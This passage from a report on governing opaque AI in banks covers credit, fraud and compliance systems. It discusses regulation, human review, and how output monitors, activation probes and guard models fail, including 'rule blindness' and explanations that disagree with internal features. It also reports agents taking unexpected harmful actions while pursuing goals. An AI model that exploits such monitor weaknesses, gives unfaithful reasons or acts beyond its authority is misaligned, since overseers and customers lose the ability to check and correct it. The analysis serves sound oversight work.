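That leaves a tension in the ruling, because the words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation, while a list of altered inputs and results describes only the model's external behavior. Such a list would still help a customer who wants to know what to change.

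A&O Shearman's *UK FCA research note on AI's role in credit decisions* describes FCA research in which people who were told more about a credit algorithm felt better able to judge its decisions but were on average worse at judging them.

The rules that already exist or have a fixed date differ in what they ask for.

| Rule | How the model works inside | Reasons for one decision | Evidence of performance |
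| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SR 26-2 | One option among several | Not covered | Central |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Not required | Specific main reasons | Not the purpose of the notice |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Design documents, abilities and limits | Main elements, on request | Accuracy and robustness |
| GDPR after the 2025 ruling | Procedure and principles, in plain terms | How different data would change the result | Not the subject of the ruling |

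A lender that operates in both places needs reasons and performance records for the same model, and neither can replace the other. A model may predict defaults very well even though its refusal letters give the wrong reasons, or it may lose money even though the letters are accurate.

### Proposals from international bodies

Supervisors have begun to ask whether existing rules on model risk fit models that nobody can fully explain. In 2025, the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, published *Managing explanations*. In it, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues argue that these rules often require explainability only implicitly, and that current explanation methods can be inaccurate or unstable. They suggest that supervisors could accept a less explainable model if it performs better and the bank manages the risk with suitable safeguards.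 They also consider tighter limits for models that determine how much capital a bank must hold.

I think this trade is sensible in principle, but it depends heavily on the evidence of better performance. Past loan records can't show how a model will perform in a recession, when a mistake about capital would be most expensive.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, consulted in 2026 on sound practices for adopting AI. One question was whether the practices strike the right balance between the risks of all AI and those of generative and agentic systems.

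In its response to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, AEPROSER, a Spanish association of outsourcing companies, distinguishes explaining a model from being able to reconstruct a decision. Reconstructing a decision means tracing it from the data, through the model and its output, to the people who reviewed it and are accountable for it.

Suppose a bank refuses someone's application in June, retrains its network in July and receives a complaint in September. The new network might score the application differently, and any explanation of that score would be about the wrong model. To reconstruct the decision, the bank needs the old parameters, the exact inputs, the cut-off in force at the time and a record of what the reviewer did. These records help the bank explain the refusal, but it could keep them all and reproduce the refusal perfectly without knowing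 the reason for it.

AEPROSER also proposes basing rules on how much opacity an institution can manage rather than on particular technologies. SR 26-2, by contrast, separates systems by type. AEPROSER's approach would avoid arguments over whether a transaction network counts as generative. However, someone would have to measure how much opacity a bank can manage, and the surveys suggest that asking the bank isn't reliable.

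### How closely to examine low-risk uses

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in July 2026 that low-risk uses of AI should face lighter regulation (Campbell 2026, *Bowman*). A good practical reason for this is that spreading the same staff over every use would leave less time for the models that can do serious harm. In the 2024 UK survey, firms rated 62% of their AI uses as low in materiality, 22% as medium and 16% as high. A bank with 500 uses in those proportions would have 80 rated high. If a full validation took one person six weeks, validating all 500 would take 3,000 person-weeks, compared with 480 for the 80 rated high.

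The weakness is that banks assign the ratings themselves, and the way they use a tool can change. A tool that summarises customer calls is low-risk until a loan officer starts reading the summaries before deciding on loans. SR 26-2 partly addresses this through its guidance that banks should watch for conditions that would make an immaterial model material.

Small risks can also add up. SR 26-2 asks banks to consider what their models have in common, such as shared data or assumptions. That works within one bank, but banks also share providers. The three largest account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that UK firms reported in 2026. A faulty update from one of them could affect many low-risk tools at many banks on the same day, and no single bank's ratings would show this combined risk.

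British regulators have chosen not to write a separate rulebook for AI. BCLP's *AI Regulation in Financial Services* describes how they rely on existing rules, including the Consumer Duty, which concerns good outcomes for customers, and a regime that holds individual senior managers responsible. These rules can cover a new kind of system immediately, without arguments over definitions. But they give banks less help in working out which tests would satisfy the regulator, a gap that the FCA's collection of good and poor practice partly fills.

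Others think supervision has to become faster. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* summarises a warning from a global survey that regulators will fall behind unless they use their own AI agents to monitor and test for risks "at machine speed". Such agents could search far more records than human examiners can. But a supervisor using them would depend on a system with the same problems as the systems it inspects, and would have to validate its own system first.

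The case for closer examination has become stronger for agents in particular, which SR 26-2 does not cover. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee wrote in its *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) that recent incidents had illustrated how difficult it is to align and control agents, both individually and in groups.

### Doubts about the human in the loop

Officials from the Bank of England and the FSB have questioned how much a bank achieves by having a person check an AI's decisions. They suggest it matters more that someone keeps overall accountability, as Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*.

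A simple calculation supports their doubts. If a lender receives 5,000 applications a day and a reviewer spends four minutes on each, the reviews take 333 hours a day, or about 42 people working full time. If 2% of the model's recommendations are wrong and the reviewers override 40% of those, roughly the rate in the November 2026 experiment on AI advice, 60 of the 100 mistakes remain uncorrected each day. The reviewers will also overturn some correct recommendations.

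Making an executive accountable for the model doesn't catch individual mistakes either, because the executive will never see most of the applications. But the executive can pay for a proper test of the reviewers, move them to the cases where the model is least reliable, or switch the model off, and has a personal reason to do so. This works only if responsibility is clear. In the 2024 UK survey, 84% of firms using AI had someone accountable for their AI framework, yet most firms named three or more people or bodies as accountable. Disputes with vendors can make responsibility even less clear, although according to Burges Salmon the established rule is that the financial firm remains liable.

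Human review also matters under European law, because the GDPR's strictest rules apply to decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Having a lender's employee approve each decision would therefore not exempt the agency from those rules if the employee almost always follows the score.

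## Oversight options for three kinds of bank system

A reviewer who almost always follows the score adds little, so a bank needs other checks. The best ones depend on the system. A credit model makes one decision per applicant, and the bank learns months later whether it was right. A payment-fraud screen has a fraction of a second to check each payment, and nearly all payments are legitimate. A compliance agent is a language model that works through a case in many steps. It handles far fewer cases but can search, write and sometimes act on accounts.

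### A credit-decision model

| Option | Would catch | Would miss | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Readable-by-design model | Points that run the wrong way, such as a reward for low income | The effect of facts nobody recorded | Usually a little accuracy, plus time to prepare inputs |
| Explanations of single decisions | Refusals based on an absurd or unlawful input | Bad approvals, and reasons the method gets wrong | Extra computing, plus tests of the method |
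| Monitor on activations | Perhaps applicants unlike those in the training data | Most faults, for lack of labelled examples | Little computing but a lot of research |
| Monitor on outputs | Sudden shifts in scores or approval rates | Errors present since launch | Low |
| Outcome testing | Poor ranking and wrong default rates | Good customers refused, and the next recession | Months of waiting |
| Limits on authority | Borderline cases, if staff judge them well | Mistakes far from the cut-off | Staff time |

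For a lender with ordinary tabular data, a readable model with outcome testing is probably the best option, because it is usually almost as accurate as a more complex model. An activation monitor is the weakest option, because the lender would need examples of the fault to train it and could usually use those examples to test for the fault directly.

A lender that gains a lot from an opaque network can still limit which applications the network decides. Suppose a scorecard with a cut-off of 600 decides every application except those within 20 points of the cut-off, which go to the network. The network would decide on an applicant with 596 points, but its errors could not approve someone with 520 or refuse someone with 680. The lender gives up any accuracy the network would have added outside that band, and it can estimate this loss from old applications.

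Lenders can also change one fact in an application and see whether the decision changes. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hidden in the Reasons*, using four open language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. Each model judged every application twice, once with the original neighbourhood's data and once with data from a mostly White neighbourhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area.

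Three of the four models refused the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the altered ones. Mistral-7B showed almost no gap in its decisions, but when it refused both versions, it usually gave more reasons for the minority one. This difference was significant in 12 of 15 combinations of state and group. It matters because the stated reasons tell applicants what to fix before they reapply, but an audit that counted only refusals would have missed it. Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood did not reliably narrow the gaps and sometimes widened them.

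A model's internal activations can also differ between groups when its decisions are equal. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Gemma-3-12B on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typically White or Black. (Both work at the Bank of England, but the paper does not represent its views.) The approval rates for the two groups were 27.27% and 27.13%, but the average difference between their activations grew through the network until just before the last layer.

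When the researchers multiplied this difference by up to 40 and added it to the middle layers, the model refused almost all of 32 applicants with White names whom it had previously approved. Differences between names from the same racial group had much less effect. Such a large change doesn't show that names affect ordinary decisions, but the model was also easy to manipulate through its prompt. With one prompt that never mentioned race, it approved 37.6% of applicants with White names and 10.0% of those with Black names.

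Llama-3.1-8B also passed the name test, even though it had the largest gap in the neighbourhood test. A lender that varied only the names would have approved it.

### A payment-fraud screen

| Option | Would catch | Would miss | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Readable-by-design model | Known patterns, such as many payments to a new account | New patterns | Potentially many false alarms |
| Explanations of single decisions | False alarms that staff can clear quickly | Fraud that raised no alarm | Computing and reading time |
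| Monitor on activations | Perhaps payments unlike past ones | Fraud that resembles honest payments | Little computing, but more false alarms |
| Monitor on outputs | A jump or drop in alarms after an update | Individual frauds | Low |
| Outcome testing | Fraud that customers report | Fraud nobody reports | Losses while reports come in |
| Limits on authority | Large losses from a wrong release | Many small losses | Delays for honest customers |

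The main difficulty is that fraud is rare. Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 payments are fraudulent, and a screen catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 900 frauds and 9,990 honest payments, so only 8.3% of its 10,890 alarms are correct. At five minutes per alarm, the reviews would take about 908 hours, or an eight-hour day for about 113 people.

A bank with two checks can act only if both flag a payment, which reduces false alarms, or if either does, which catches more fraud. The table covers only the case where the second check is as accurate as the first. Errors are independent if a mistake by one check doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. In the "half shared" rows, the second check repeats half of the first check's mistakes.

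| Rule for an alarm | Frauds caught | Frauds missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First check alone | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| Both flag it, independent errors | 810 | 190 | 100 | 89% |
| Both flag it, half shared | 850 | 150 | 4,995 | 15% |
| Either flags it, independent errors | 990 | 10 | 19,880 | 4.7% |
| Either flags it, half shared | 950 | 50 | 14,985 | 6.0% |

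If the two checks make independent errors, requiring both to agree cuts the number of reviewers needed from 113 to about 10, but the bank misses 90 more frauds. If the checks share half of their errors, the bank still needs about 61 reviewers. Shared errors also weaken the rule meant to catch more fraud, raising the number of undetected frauds from 10 to 50.

Two checks are likely to share errors if they use the same data or learned from the same past cases. If investigators never recognised a certain scam, both models will have learned to treat it as legitimate. A phone call to the customer is slower but fails for different reasons. If the bank requires both checks to agree, the second can be slow because it only has to run on the 10,890 flagged payments.

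Limiting a system's authority reduces the harm each error can do. A screen that can only hold a payment for an hour does less harm when it is wrong than one that can freeze an account. The bank might let the screen release small payments on its own but require a second check for large ones.

### An agent that reviews compliance cases

Banks already use such agents. FNBO, a bank in Omaha, says its agents halve the time needed to research alerts about fraud, sanctions and money laundering, according to *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime* (Crosman, 2026). That figure does not measure whether their conclusions are right. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic sells about ten ready-made agents that firms can adapt to their own approval chains, for work such as underwriting, credit memos and identity checks on customers. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening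 in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes an agent that searches the web for bad news about a customer, reads what it finds and calculates a risk score.

| Option | Would catch | Would miss | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Readable-by-design workflow | Skipped steps, if ordinary code fixes their order | Bad judgement within a step | Less flexibility |
| Explanations of single decisions | Claims that the cited documents don't support | Plausible reasons that played no part in the answer | Time to check sources |
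| Monitor on activations | Some confident mistakes | Faults unlike those in its training examples | Access to the model and labelled cases |
| Monitor on outputs and actions | Forbidden or unusual actions | Harmful sequences of normal-looking actions | Computing for a second model |
| Outcome testing | Errors on planted cases with known answers | Criminals whom nobody ever identifies | Experts to prepare cases |
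| Limits on authority | Actions the agent has no permission to take | Bad advice that staff accept | Slower work |

The readable option applies only to the workflow, because no one can write a language model's judgement as a short list of rules. Replacing the agent with fixed rules can produce more false alarms. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), a system of rules and thresholds for money-laundering alerts found 78% of the suspicious ones, but only 18% of those it escalated were suspicious. A language model that used only the alert itself found 60%, and 31% of those it escalated were suspicious. The best system, which retrieved evidence before deciding, scored 0.62 on a combined measure of these two rates, where 1 is perfect. The language model alone scored 0.41 and the rules scored 0.29.

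An agent can cause harm without malfunctioning. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warns that an unexpected action an agent takes while pursuing its assigned goal may be hard to spot in real time, and problems can compound while the agent keeps working. Limits on the agent's authority help even when monitoring misses the mistake. Cao (2026), in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, argues that banks must decide how much to delegate, what errors would cost and who can intervene. For example, a bank might let an agent pause payments, up to an hourly cap, but not close accounts.

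Output monitors for compliance can flag a violation even without the relevant rule. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested activation probes and *guard models*, separate classifiers that check text for violations. In one example, a company keeps personal data for 400 days although a rule requires deletion within 90. A guard model flagged this correctly, but it also flagged the case after the researchers replaced the rule with an unrelated one or deleted it.

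Some guard models never receive the rule, so their verdicts could not have reflected a change to it. Another received the rule and identified the governing clause 91% to 95% of the time, but its verdict barely changed when the researchers replaced that clause with one that allowed the conduct. If a bank raised an agent's payment limit from 10,000 to 50,000, such monitors might judge a payment of 20,000 the same way as before.

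Sadhu and colleagues call this *rule blindness* and found it in every fast detector they tested. If a bank paired a probe with a guard model, both checks would therefore share this error. Models that reasoned step by step took the rule into account, so they make a better but slower second check. The probe's false-positive rate also rose to between 77% and 94% when the researchers reused one threshold across subject areas.

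### Internal features in financial language models

Karataev (2026), in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks*, argues that success in this work increasingly depends on recognising when not to trust a machine's output. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested whether a model's activations can help with this. Three open language models answered questions about company filings, such as how much a figure had changed, and Wang trained a linear probe on each model's activations to predict whether an answer was wrong.

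One of the models, Qwen3-8B, got about 301 of every 1,000 answers wrong. For about 190 of those, it gave the same answer in all eight repeated attempts, so asking again would not have revealed the mistake. The table shows how many errors a bank would catch by reviewing the 200 answers that each method ranks as most suspicious.

| How the bank picks 200 of 1,000 answers | Errors caught, of about 301 |
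| --- | --- |
| At random | 60 |
| By asking the model whether its answer is true | 111 |
| By combining four signals from the model's output | 114 |
| By the probe | 135 |

The probe is useful for deciding what to review first, but it misses more than half of the errors. For Llama-3.1-8B, it did no better than the combined output signals. A probe trained on one set of financial questions also worked much worse on another set, so a bank would have to train one for each task.

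The earliest of these studies, *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models* (2024), asked GPT-2 Small whether a customer's complaint described a breach of fair-lending law, then measured how much each layer contributed to the answer. Both the attention and MLP layers contributed. The study examined how a small model handles a compliance question and did not test a compliance tool.

Working at Barclays, Tatsat and Shater (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to Google's Gemma models in *Beyond the Black Box*. They had Gemma-2B rate financial news on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive, then strengthened a feature related to credit risk. The number of "very positive" sentences the model rated correctly rose from 654 to 953. They don't report strengthening an unrelated feature for comparison, so the gain may not depend on the feature's meaning.

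Their other two uses are closer to monitoring, but the published evidence consists of a few examples. One use is to flag loan notes when bias-related features make up a large share of the active features. In a test on five invented sentences, this method flagged the three biased ones and passed the two neutral ones. The share was 36% to 41% in the biased sentences and 25% to 28% in the neutral ones, which is not a large gap.

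The other use is detecting answers that may be made up. If two finance-related features account for less than 20% of total activation, the system retrieves documents before answering. Tatsat and Shater illustrate this with one question about filing deadlines. The method seems to measure whether the model is dealing with finance, so it could easily miss a false answer about finance.

*A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (Chen, Didisheim and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence. The researchers selected 7,278 features related to economics from the 131,072 in a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B and sorted them into 46 topics. They then offered the model two projects with equal risk, one worth more than the other. A more cautious investor should still choose the more valuable project. The model did so no matter how much they strengthened a feature for risk aversion. When they instead prompted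 it more and more strongly to avoid risk, it eventually chose the less valuable project. The prompting also changed many unrelated features.

Chen and colleagues also used features from news articles to predict share prices. A portfolio based on the labelled features had a Sharpe ratio (return per unit of risk) of 5.22, compared with 3.67 for one based on the model's ordinary activations, which people can't read. They also found that the model's explanations of its forecasts disagreed sharply with the features that had contributed to those forecasts. A compliance team should therefore be wary of filing an agent's stated reasons as a record of how it decided.

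Tatsat and Shater describe credit scoring, fraud detection and bankruptcy prediction as possible uses of these methods for lenders. They wrote in 2025 that the methods were not yet widely known or used in real financial systems.

### What J-space research could change

*Anthropic cracks Claude's black box open. Banks may benefit*, an article in the trade newspaper American Banker, makes a case for using such methods in bank governance. Most oversight of language models now relies on prompts, retrieved documents and human review, but the article argues that it may eventually move to the model's internal representations. A model may produce the same false sentence because it recalled a fact incorrectly or because it detected a problem and made up an answer anyway. These two cases may leave different traces in the J-space, and a bank would want to treat the second much more seriously.

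Once better tools let banks inspect how a model reached an answer, regulators and auditors may expect them to do so. The article also suggests that developers might train principles such as disclosure and fairness into a model's internal reasoning. Training against the readouts could make them less reliable, as with any monitor.

American Banker cautions that the J-lens is "not yet a production-grade governance tool" and that the findings come from Anthropic's models. The partial replication on Qwen supports that caution. Without published error rates, a bank could reasonably use J-lens readouts only to choose which cases to investigate.

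### When the bank rents the model

Many banks could not use these tools today even if they worked perfectly. A bank that rents a language model usually exchanges only text with the vendor, and the activations stay on the vendor's computers. Wang's probe therefore works only on models that the bank runs itself. With a rented model, the bank can still ask the model whether an answer is true, or use the output token probabilities if the vendor provides them. *Beyond the black box* (Bochman, 2026), a set of notes from a talk by Tatsat, also reports that internal methods are more feasible for open-weight models than for closed commercial ones.

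Running an open-weight model solves the access problem, but the bank then has to secure and maintain it, and may have to accept a less capable model.

A vendor could instead run a probe itself and return a score with each answer. This would reveal little about the model and require almost no extra computing. But a general "error score" might fail on the bank's cases, because probes transfer poorly between tasks. The bank would need to supply labelled examples, perhaps invented ones to protect customers, and test the score on others the vendor had never received.

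An outside auditor could do work that the vendor has no reason to do well. With the kind of access METR now has at Anthropic, an auditor could change the model's activations, compare its stated reasons with its internal features, and publish how often each monitor fails. One audit could serve hundreds of banks that rent the same model. Its findings would apply only to the version tested, so the banks would also need notice of every update. These arrangements are proposals, but a bank can already ask for them when negotiating a contract.

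### Justifying an opaque system by its results

A bank can sometimes justify using an opaque system without access to its internals if it can measure what happens to the people affected. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from medicine, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, AI decided whether a scan needed one radiologist or two and helped them find suspicious areas.

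The main measure was the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher with AI. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore showed that the rate with AI was not much higher, but did not establish that it was lower.

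Screening with AI also detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both groups had the same rate of correct all-clears, 98.5%. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* summarises earlier results, which showed a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading work. These results did not require anyone to explain what the AI's internal features meant. But the trial tested radiologists working with AI, so it does not justify removing the radiologists.

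The design worked because the groups were random and large, and because missed cancers were eventually detected in both. Of the three systems, a fraud screen comes closest to meeting these conditions. A bank could randomly assign customers to the old screen or a new one and count the frauds they later report. Suppose each group makes five million payments, of which 5,000 are fraudulent. If the old screen misses 500 and the new one 400, the difference is more than three standard errors. Staff would also have to contact a sample of customers with blocked payments to find out how many of those payments were legitimate.

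Lenders can run a similar trial by randomly assigning applicants to two credit models and comparing profit per applicant a year or more later. They don't need to know whether the refused applicants would have repaid, because refusing good customers lowers a model's profit per applicant. But a trial in good years gives little evidence of how the models would perform in a recession. The more profitable model could also still treat some groups unfairly, so the lender would have to test for that separately.

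A trial would work much less well for money-laundering reviews, because they have no equivalent of an interval cancer. If an agent wrongly clears a launderer, the bank may never find out. The bank could randomly assign cases to investigators with and without the agent, mix in planted cases, and have experts judge the results without knowing which investigators had used the agent. This would measure ordinary mistakes on cases that experts can recognise.

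Rare disasters are even harder to measure. If an agent with power over accounts handles 30,000 cases without one, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence. At 100,000 cases a year, that would mean ten disasters. The bank can limit the damage from each by capping how much money the agent can move before a person has to approve the next payment.
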